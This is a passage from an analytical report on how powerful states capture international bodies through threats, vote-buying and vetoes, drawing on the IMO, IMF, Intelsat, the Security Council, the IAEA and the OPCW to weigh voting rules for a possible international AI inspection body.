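Opponents could have stopped the framework with fewer votes than they needed to delay it. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* says adoption was expected to need two thirds of the eligible countries. If the 106 governments that took sides on the delay had voted on the framework itself, 36 refusals would have been enough. But a nervous government probably found it easier to vote for delay, because it could say it still supported the aim. The delay also suited some supporters of the framework. Hill Dickinson's *IMO's Net-Zero Framework* says members seemed keen to avoid adopting the rules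 on a narrow vote.

### Which governments moved, and why

China voted for the framework in April and for the delay in October. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea supported the framework in April but later abstained, according to Marine Link. World Ports' *Landmark global shipping deal abandoned under US threats* reports that the Bahamas and Antigua and Barbuda also changed their positions. Argentina abstained in April and later opposed the framework, according to Terra Daily.

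The two Caribbean states fit the definition of capture best. They rely heavily on American visitors, and the private threats were aimed at countries like them. China was far more able to resist, and it was negotiating tariffs with Washington that month, so it may have been bargaining over something larger. Greece and Cyprus have big shipping industries that would have had to pay the charge. Argentina's government shares President Trump's dislike of climate agreements and probably needed little persuasion.

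Researchers at University College London first treated the changed votes as evidence that the American threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. After another week of meetings, they still called American and Saudi pressure central but wrote that the full explanation was "difficult to decompose", as India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions* reports. This more cautious view seems right, because the governments were voting on different questions in April and October, and many that voted for the delay had never declared a position.

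In spring 2026, members discussed the framework without having to decide on it. The same researchers counted 59 governments willing to use it as the basis for further work, according to World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. These included five that had voted for the delay and ten that had abstained or taken no position, while only two governments moved the other way. This is some further evidence that pressure had suppressed support, since one would then expect support to return when there was no decision to make. But most of the 57 governments that had voted for the delay still didn't support using the framework, including 14 that took no position.

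The IMO's size protected it less than the earlier calculations might suggest. They assumed that each member had to be won over separately, but a single announcement can threaten every supporter. The United States could hardly have punished 63 governments at once, including China and the whole EU, but a small island state had more reason to worry because it would be easy to punish alone. Wright said American officials had been told that approval was a foregone conclusion. If the small states believed this too, each would have seen little point in risking visa restrictions for a vote that wouldn't change the result.

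### What happened when the framework came back

The United States kept up its campaign. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* describes a draft State Department cable, written before the spring 2026 meeting, that called for ending consideration of the framework. In November a working group ended without an agreed text, although most governments that spoke still supported the framework's design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

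The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December. The IMO had reserved the last day for the special session that could adopt the framework, but gave it to the regular committee instead, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. Members did not vote on adoption. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from states that supported the measures.

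The committee approved a three-page outline for further talks. It is weaker than the framework in several ways, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It replaces the two levels of emissions target with a single level that would split into two at an unspecified date. It also lets companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to clean up shipping, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into a fund that would help poorer countries. That idea came from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

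Carbon Brief reports that most governments, including those of the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the framework. Its opponents had won a year's delay with a simple majority vote to adjourn. After that year they didn't need a majority, because the committee's reluctance to vote gave them something close to the veto they would have had under consensus. A similar body for AI might have a good voting rule and still avoid using it whenever a powerful government objected. One safeguard would be to require a vote by a fixed date and let a majority postpone it only once.

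Even if a vote to adopt the rules had succeeded, they might not have taken effect. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) describes two options in the October draft. Under tacit acceptance, the rules would take effect unless a third of the treaty's parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, formally objected. Under explicit acceptance, two thirds of the parties, with half the tonnage, would have to notify the IMO that they agreed. Only tacit acceptance would let a government that feared the United States help the framework by doing nothing.

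Tonnage serves the same purpose here as population does in the EU, but it gives much less protection. Ships are registered mainly under a few flags, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have well over 40% of the tonnage. Ships & Ports' *IMO Member States Push Back Against US Tariff Threats* notes that many such states depend heavily on American trade and investment. To block a decision under the EU's second condition, a patron must win over at least one large state or 13 small ones, but under the IMO's it can defeat a large majority with a handful of small states.

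### Whether outvoted states comply or leave

Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to hold a vote in December. He argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines, implementing the rules and certifying compliance (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is the main objection to majority voting in any body that relies on its members to carry out its decisions, because outvoted governments may be slow to comply and the angriest may leave.

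In 2015, a majority in the EU Council outvoted Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia to move 120,000 asylum seekers from the countries where they had arrived. Hungary took none and Czechia took 12. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice and lost. In 2020, long after the scheme had expired, the court ruled that Hungary, Czechia and Poland had broken EU law.

But losing the vote doesn't explain who complied. Poland voted for the scheme but took nobody after its government changed, while Romania voted against it and took several hundred people. Governments usually vote against things they don't want to do, so they would probably comply less with those decisions under any voting rule. A fair test would compare outvoted governments with equally reluctant ones that had agreed under pressure. Hungary's broken promise on the Ukraine loan suggests that agreement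 under pressure is unreliable too.

Germany lost the vote on electric car duties, but its customs officers have collected them. Carmakers, including BMW, challenged the duties in court. Germany probably complied partly because refusing would have put the whole EU customs union at risk, and it has far more to lose from that than from one set of duties.

Some governments leave after being outvoted. In September 2018, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling. Japan withdrew the following year and began hunting whales commercially in its own waters. It also ended its Antarctic hunt, which it had conducted under the commission's research exemption. A government that hosts a frontier developer could leave an AI body more easily than Germany could leave the customs union, and inspectors would then lose access to its data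 centres.

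## Weighted votes, double majorities and permanent vetoes

The EU and the IMO give each state one vote, then add a second condition based on population in the EU and tonnage at the IMO. Other bodies give their members different numbers of votes, which can stop a patron from capturing the body by buying the cheapest members. In the earlier example, two large funders held 15 votes each and 18 members held one each. An outsider that captured all 18 small members would still have to win over a funder to pass or block a decision. However, the funders may themselves be the patrons.

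### How bodies set the weights

The World Bank gives votes mainly for the capital that each member has put in. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, starts from economic size. According to Forethought, the IMF's formula combines national income, openness to trade, the variability of a country's foreign receipts, and reserves. Both institutions also divide about 5% of votes equally among members. Commodity organisations have often based votes on imports and exports. Sometimes governments settle the weights by bargaining. Under the EU's Treaty of Nice, for example, Germany and France each had 29 votes in the Council, although France had about 20 million fewer people.

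How members cast their votes can matter as much as how those votes are weighted. On the IMF's board, small countries form groups, each of which elects a director to cast all its votes. A patron that captures a director's home government may therefore also gain the votes of several other countries, at least until the group elects someone else.

### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose a body has four members, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. The Banzhaf index measures how often each member could change a result. To calculate it, one lists every group of members with enough votes to pass a decision, then marks each member whose departure would leave the group without enough votes. A member's index is its share of all the marks.

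If a decision needs 51 votes, seven groups can pass it:

| Group voting yes | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A has five of the 12 marks (42%), B and C have three each (25%), and D has one (8%). B has ten more votes than C but no more power.

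If the quota rises to 75, only three groups can pass a decision. A, B and C have 90 votes together and A, B and D have 80, and either group would fall short if it lost any member. All four together have 100 votes and can lose either C or D, but not A or B. A and B now have three of the eight marks each (37.5%), while C and D have one each (12.5%). A and B have also both gained a veto, because a member has a veto if its votes exceed the total minus the quota, which is 25 here.

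A's index has fallen even though A can now block any decision, because the index combines two powers that Coleman separated, preventing action and initiating it. A's power to prevent action has risen. It could defeat five of the seven winning groups by leaving them at a quota of 51, and can defeat all three at 75. But its power to initiate action has fallen. It could turn five of the nine losing groups into winners by joining them at 51, and only three of 13 at 75.

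The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is a poor assumption when one member depends on another. Suppose the quota is 51 and A captures D. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so A can now block any decision. A member's value to a patron depends on which votes the patron already controls, so D's ten votes were enough to give A a veto even though D had 8% of the power by the index.

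### One-country vetoes at the IMF and the Asian bank

The IMF needs 85% of votes to change its members' quotas or amend its founding agreement. The United States has about 16.5%, so it is the only member that can block either on its own. Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in the 1970s as the American share fell towards 20%, which kept the veto in place. Because the veto covers quota changes, the United States can also block any change that would take its share below 15% and end the veto.

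In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that would double quotas and shift about 6% of them towards emerging economies. The Obama administration supported it, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. Anyone who can delay a decision inside a country can in practice hold its veto, so an outsider may not need to capture the government.

China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) partly out of frustration with such delays, and gave itself a similar veto. The bank's most important decisions, such as raising capital and choosing a president, need three quarters of the votes and two thirds of the members. China has about 26.5% of the votes, enough to block these decisions alone, and both presidents so far have been Chinese. China would lose its veto if new votes for other members raised the total by more than about 6%, but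 it can block a general capital increase that would do this.

A patron without China's help could still block these decisions at the AIIB by winning the support of more than a third of the members, however small they were. The IMF doesn't require a minimum share of members to approve quota changes, so a patron would gain very little there by winning the support of the smallest members.

### Whom the weighted lenders favour

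Large shareholders may also influence what the body hands out. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) assembles data on contributions, votes and spending at more than 60 international organisations from 1920 to 2024. It measures how close each developing country was to the G7 group of rich countries by counting the cooperation agreements it had signed with them over the previous five years, and classes the top quarter in each year as aligned.

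About 70% of the lending by the World Bank's main arm went to aligned countries, which had 52% of the developing world's population and 48% of its income. At the IMF, 67% of lending went to aligned countries with 6% of the population and 3% of the income. The UN's agencies, where money buys fewer votes, gave about 20% of their funds to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members. Druschke and Nievas also calculate that, relative to national income, a 1% share of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much as the richest fifth.

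The World Bank comparison is probably the easiest to interpret. The IMF makes very large loans to a few countries in crisis, so a handful of programmes can dominate its figures. The UN comparison is less direct because the permanent members include Russia and China, and the UN pays for different things, such as emergency relief. Druschke and Nievas also compared the same country at different times and looked at elections that brought in a new government. The association remained, but they caution against treating it as strictly causal.

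They add a recent example, which they call anecdotal. In September 2025, markets turned against Argentina after President Milei's party lost a local election. On 22 September, the US Treasury secretary called the country an important partner. The World Bank announced faster support the next day, and the head of the IMF signalled support soon afterwards. These events don't show that anybody gave an order, and both institutions were already lending to Argentina.

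An AI body that only ran inspections would have few benefits to hand out. One that allocated chips or access to models would be more like these lenders, and its largest shareholders could use those benefits to win votes in other bodies too.

### Intelsat: votes by use of the satellites

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a global communications satellite system. Members received votes according to their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the American share. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives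 the United States 61 votes out of 100. Later members could take no more than 17% of the total, so the American share could never fall much below 51%.

Most matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so the United States had a veto without the treaty naming it.

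The United States also needed 12.5 votes from other countries for these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 together, so at least one European country had to agree. If the committee hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for several of the most urgent matters. Europe could then delay a decision but couldn't stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported the United States. Britain's 8.4 votes were just short of the lower requirement, so its support alone wasn't enough.

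The American votes belonged to COMSAT, a company that Congress had created for the purpose. COMSAT was both the largest voter and the manager of the system, and its management fee was one of the 14 matters that needed outside support. An AI body might take the same sensible precaution if a developer also worked for it.

Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no governor on its board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. JAXA's *Article IX* sets out two ways to pass a substantive decision. Either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their votes, could pass it. Under the second route, a member with 40% of the votes could no longer block a decision alone and needed three other governors to refuse as well. The EU Council's blocking rule now similarly combines states and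 population.

The members usually decided unanimously, as the treaty required them to try to do. The weights probably still affected the result, since a government that knows it will lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

Forethought argues that Intelsat is a promising model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant tasks. The United States led in satellites and could have built the system alone, but it accepted partners and some limits on its control. The founders negotiated quickly because there were few of them and because they left the permanent rules for later. The founders of an AGI project might do the same if AGI seemed close.

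Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes a division of voting shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and further members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

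Companies could own shares but not vote, which could let the United States reach two thirds alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The founders' condition would still require five partners, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits it.

Those partners would be exposed to pressure, because members would gain the right to buy frontier chips and most of the founders already rely on American models or cloud services. The note includes some protection that doesn't depend on votes. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Several founders also make equipment or chips that the United States needs, so the dependence would be mutual.

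Intelsat's partners could accept American control for a few years because they expected the technology to spread and their own position to improve. With AGI the leader might pull further ahead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until a new agreement replaced them, so failure to agree would have preserved the American position. A partner in an AI project would be safer if the American majority expired on a fixed date, because failure to agree would then weaken the United States.

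Running a service also differs from overseeing one. Intelsat's largest users had an interest in satellites that worked. If an AI safety body gave votes by computing power, its largest voters would be the states whose companies it had to inspect. If inspections needed a simple majority, a state with 60% of the computing power could block every inspection of its own companies. It could also gain votes by building more data centres, which the body might need to restrain.

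Supporters of such a weighting can reply that the body can't inspect a data centre without its host's cooperation, and that a host may not join without a large say. This is a fair argument for giving hosts some weight, but not for letting them decide alone. If inspections needed two thirds of the votes, a host capped at 40% could still block them. Adding Intelsat's second route would let 17 of the 20 governments order an inspection over the host's objection. The host could still stop it by capturing three other governments, which would cost $30 million at the prices used earlier.

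### Double majorities and chambers

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with a rule of this kind. Under the 1987 text, tightening the controls on a listed chemical required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption. The largest users of the chemicals therefore had the most power over the limits. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. These decisions bind all parties, including those that voted against them. The parties have relied on consensus, however, so no determined patron has tested the voting rule.

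The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, combines equal and weighted votes. If consensus fails, a decision needs support from both 60% of the participating countries and countries that provide 60% of the contributions. A patron that wants to force a decision through must win over many recipients, which depend on aid, and several large donors, which usually don't. But it can block a decision with just over 40% of either the countries or the contributions.

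The gap between the votes needed to pass a decision and the votes needed to block one is even larger in the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters. The council has 36 members and four chambers. Large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining and large exporters each have a chamber of four members. The fourth chamber contains the developing countries among the other members. A substantive decision normally needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

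With all 36 members voting, a patron would need 24 votes to force a decision and would have to avoid defeat in every chamber. Blocking a decision would take either 13 members overall or three from a chamber of four. If the exporters all depended on one buyer, that buyer could hold a veto even if most of the other members supported the decision.

The same trade-off applies in the 20-member AI body. Suppose an inspection needs votes from three of the five members that host frontier developers and eight of the 15 that don't. Suppose also that the hosts are the most expensive members to capture, at $80 million to $100 million each.

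| Rule | Cheapest way to block | Cheapest way to force |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (11 of 20) | Ten members, $275 million | 11 members, $330 million |
| Double majority (3 of 5 hosts and 8 of 15 others) | Eight non-hosts, $180 million | Three hosts and eight others, $435 million |
| Qualified majority (14 of 20) | Seven members, $140 million | 14 members, $525 million |

Buying a decision costs more under a double majority than under a simple majority, but buying a veto costs less. The main weakness of the double majority is that the hosts may block inspections without being paid. If three of them want to protect their own developers, no inspection can pass. Dividing members by what they depend on, such as their main chip supplier, would make it harder for one supplier to force a decision, but it would also give that supplier a whole chamber in which to seek a veto.

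Chamber majorities can be more useful when they are required to reject a recommendation rather than to adopt it. When the Seabed Authority's legal and technical commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. This favours the states that sponsor mining companies, such as Nauru. If an AI body applied the same rule to its inspectors' recommendations, a patron that wanted to block one would need a majority of the hosts and a majority of the other members, as well as the 14 votes that the EU's reverse rule would already require. A captured chief inspector would also be more dangerous, because members would find it harder to reject a bad recommendation.

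### The Security Council's permanent vetoes

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against. This is almost equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 of the 45 votes for a decision. The five permanent members and any four others together have exactly 39 votes, but without one permanent member, the other fourteen have only 38. The one difference is that a permanent member on the Council can abstain without blocking the decision.

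Leaving abstentions aside, 848 groups of UN Security Council members can pass a decision. Each permanent member is essential to all 848, while each elected member is essential to only 84. The Banzhaf index therefore gives each permanent member 16.7% of the power and each elected member 1.7%. The extra US aid that elected members receive suggests that their votes are worth more than this. A patron with its own veto still needs nine votes to get anything adopted, and it may also value a large majority for the appearance of support, which the index doesn't measure.

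Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes cast against 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025. Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The records don't attribute the other two. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto in 1989. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986.

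Permanent members have vetoed at least three more drafts in 2026. In April, China and Russia blocked a draft on security in the Strait of Hormuz that 11 members supported (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026). In September, they blocked another with 11 supporters, on monitoring sanctions against Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). In October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara. These vetoes bring Russia's total to at least 158 and China's to at least 23. The figures exclude drafts that governments dropped because they expected a veto.

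Permanent members of the UN Security Council often use their vetoes on behalf of others. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on the war in Syria since 2011. One draft treaty would give the United States and China permanent vetoes in an AI body. A developer in either country could then protect itself from inspection by persuading only its own government.

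The Western Sahara vote shows that a veto's effect can depend on what happens when no resolution passes. The American draft would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027 and supported Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed it and then proposed extending the mission for a year, but got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate ran out the next day, six months before the end date in the American draft. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, attributes the end of the mission to the veto, but the 11 abstentions mattered just as much. An AI body could avoid this, and the similar problem with the WTO's judges, by letting its inspectors' mandate continue until members voted to end it, so that a veto would keep the inspectors in place.

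Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing the subject in an emergency session. Every government that has cast a veto since then has chosen to speak at the meeting, but the record of 2024 suggests that these meetings didn't discourage vetoes much. Security Council Report also discusses reviving a neglected rule in the UN Charter that requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on it. An AI body could require the same of a state whose company faces inspection. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, although the state could still pressure the voting members.

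The great powers made the veto a condition of creating the UN in 1945, and the other governments gave in. Removing it would require an amendment that all five permanent members ratified. An AI body might also have to offer vetoes to get powerful states to join, but it could limit them to certain decisions and let them expire unless the members voted to renew them. Those limits would have to be in the founding treaty, because a state that already held a veto could block them later.

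## Boards, secretariats and automatic triggers: the IAEA, the chemical weapons body and the Iran sanctions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its staff schedule ordinary inspections under agreements that each state has already signed, without a vote by member governments. A government that wants to protect another state therefore can't cancel an inspection by capturing a few members. Governments vote later, on how to respond if a state cheats or keeps inspectors out.

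### Who sits on the IAEA's Board

Most of those votes take place in the Board of Governors, which has 35 members with one vote each. Thirteen of them hold seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists them for the year to September 2026 as Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The outgoing Board chooses these countries, so they help choose themselves, and most return every year. The General Conference, where all the agency's members meet, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms.

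Changing this arrangement is very hard. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiations over the Board's composition. In 1999 members agreed to expand the Board to 43 seats, but two thirds of all members must ratify an amendment, and the Board still has 35 seats.

Under the IAEA's Statute, most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. The budget needs two thirds, and the Board's own rules set the same threshold for appointing the Director General, who heads the staff. If all 35 members vote, it takes 18 votes to find that a state has broken its obligations, but only 12 to block a budget or a candidate for Director General. A state with 12 votes on its side can therefore use the budget and the appointment to put pressure on the staff whose work leads to a finding, even though it can't block the finding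 itself.

The quorum is another weak point. Two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, must be present, so 12 members could block any decision by staying away. In November 2025, a resolution on Iran passed with 19 votes in favor, while 15 members abstained or voted against it. Those 15 could have blocked it by walking out together, but a walkout would have been conspicuous, and governments that abstain usually want to avoid attention. If a meeting of an AI body lacked a quorum, its rules could let a second meeting decide with whichever members attend.

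### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

| Step | What has to happen | Who can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors visit sites and check records | The inspected state, by refusing access |
| Report | Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board | The Director General, by delaying or softening the report |
| Finding | The Board finds the state in non-compliance | Half of the members voting, or 12 members who stay away |
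| Referral | The Board reports the state to the UN Security Council | The Board, by postponing the report |
| Action | The Council orders the state to comply or imposes sanctions | Any permanent member, or any seven of the 15 members |

Iran has tested all of these steps. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to non-compliance, DW reported. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later joined the attacks, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites.

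The Statute obliges the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council but sets no deadline. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States published by the UK government, describes how the Board put off the report at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to change course. The Board made the report on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The governments that drafted the finding accepted the delay, so it doesn't look like capture. But a patron that had lost the vote on a finding could use the lack of a deadline to try to block the report. An AI body could make the report automatic after, say, 60 days unless its board voted for more time.

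In 2006 a referral from the Board led the Council to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and then to impose sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a similar response unlikely now, because China and Russia oppose the new referral and can veto any action. At a Council meeting on 27 October 2026, Rafael Grossi, the Director General, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026), Grossi told the Board three weeks later that his staff had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran still hadn't accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

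### Do economic ties predict the Iran votes?

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and give information on its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

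The Board votes in closed meetings, and most of what outsiders know comes from diplomats. The later counts are from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's report on the referral. Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. Burkina Faso also voted against the June 2025 resolution, and Niger voted against the other three.

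In a rough comparison, neither trade with China nor American aid predicts well how countries voted in June 2025. Australia sells about a third of its exports to China, and China is the largest trading partner of both Japan and South Korea, yet all three supported the finding. Brazil and South Africa, which also trade more with China than with any other country, abstained. Egypt gets more than $1 billion of US military aid in most years, but it abstained too.

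Alliances fit the pattern much better. Of the 18 countries that voted with the United States, 12 are its allies through NATO or Pacific defence treaties, though Thailand, another treaty ally, abstained. Allies tend to share intelligence and fears about the same countries, so voting with the United States needn't mean that a country was captured.

Burkina Faso and Niger fit the definition of capture best. Both are poor, and their military governments turned to Russia for security after breaking with France. Niger also depends on a Chinese company to produce and export its oil. But France was one of the four sponsors, and resentment of France could explain both countries' votes without any pressure from Moscow or Beijing.

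The Board's membership was the same for the November 2025 and September 2026 votes, going by the IAEA's published list (IAEA, 2025), so at least four governments must have moved from abstaining to supporting the resolutions. Between those votes, Iran had attacked several Gulf states and Jordan. Saudi Arabia and Jordan both had seats on the Board, and if they were among the governments that switched, the attacks gave them an obvious reason of their own. Changes in membership make longer comparisons harder. In November 2022 a resolution criticising Iran passed by 26 votes to two, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, but many of those governments had left the Board by 2025.

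No undecided government could have expected its vote to matter much in September 2026, because 17 of the 34 members who could vote had sponsored the resolution. If the other 17 had all voted against it, the vote would only have been tied. A patron might have changed one of their votes with a small threat, but would have gained almost nothing by doing so. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) blamed the November resolution on Western pressure and superior numbers, though numbers alone could explain the result.

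India's earlier votes on Iran give much better evidence of pressure. India voted to find Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and to report it to the Security Council in February 2006, although the two countries were friendly and hoped to build a gas pipeline. At the time, India was negotiating the nuclear deal with the United States that led to India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Shortly before the second vote, the US ambassador, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal would probably die in Congress if India didn't vote against Iran. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department non-proliferation official, said in 2007 that the United States had "coerced" India's votes. India maintained that it had made its own decision. In June 2025 India abstained, even though it wanted a trade agreement with the United States. One possible difference is that in 2006 the ambassador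 tied the deal to the vote.

### Leverage through the IAEA's budget

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and usually pays late in the year, which leaves the agency short of cash for months. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. The United States could therefore owe almost half of the agency's annual regular budget and still vote, while a small state can lose its vote over an amount that would barely affect the agency's finances.

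This rule affected the Iran votes. Paraguay and Venezuela couldn't vote in June 2025, and Reuters reports that Venezuela couldn't take part a year later. In September 2026 one member again had no vote because of unpaid dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The poorest members owe only a few thousand euros a year, so a patron could very cheaply restore a friendly government's vote by paying its dues. The General Conference can also let a member vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control, so a majority has some choice over who votes.

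The agency also helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop pests and water supplies. The Statute forbids political conditions on this help if they conflict with the agency's rules, but voluntary contributions pay for most of it and donors can choose which projects to support. This could give donors influence over a government that wants a radiotherapy centre, for example. The studies of UN voting found little clear effect from project aid, so this is probably a smaller danger than late payment.

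### Chemical weapons inspections that are hard to stop

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, has a stronger inspection rule than the IAEA. Its 41-member Executive Council normally needs 28 votes for a substantive decision. But any member state can ask the Director-General for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires three quarters of the Council's members, or 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection may take part in this decision.

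With the same threshold, stopping an inspection in the 20-member AI body would take 15 votes. At the prices used earlier, buying those votes would cost a patron $600 million, compared with $140 million to block an inspection that needed 14 votes in favour. The patron would also have to reach all 15 governments in half a day.

Harassing a rival would become much cheaper. Suppose a patron captures one cheap member and has it request an inspection of a rival's laboratory. That member and the laboratory's home state can't vote, which leaves 18 members, and the patron needs only four of them to refuse to stop the inspection. Capturing all five governments would cost $75 million, compared with $525 million to force an inspection through with 14 votes.

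The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the damage from a bad inspection request by letting the inspected state protect its secrets. The state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. That is enough time to delete the records of a training run, though it may be too short to clean up a chemical plant. An AI body would need a way to preserve those records as soon as somebody requested an inspection.

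No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments may fear a request in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. If such fears keep members from asking, a patron doesn't have to block an inspection. The IAEA's Director General can request a special inspection himself, but the state can refuse it, as North Korea did in 1993. An AI body could let both its members and its chief inspector start an inspection, so that a patron would have to discourage all of them.

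### The 2018 vote on blaming attackers

Until 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal. In June 2018 the United Kingdom took the question to a special meeting of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. The members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation's staff the power to identify the attackers. The decision needed two thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions, so it would have failed if 12 supporters had voted against it.

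Later that year Russia and other opponents tried to stop the investigators' work by blocking the budget, but members approved it by 99 votes to 27. In 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. They could do this without another vote, so a government that wanted to protect Syria would have needed to influence the staff or persuade members to withdraw the power. The investigators couldn't punish anybody, which probably made governments more willing to let them work without supervision.

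### How the United States removed José Bustani

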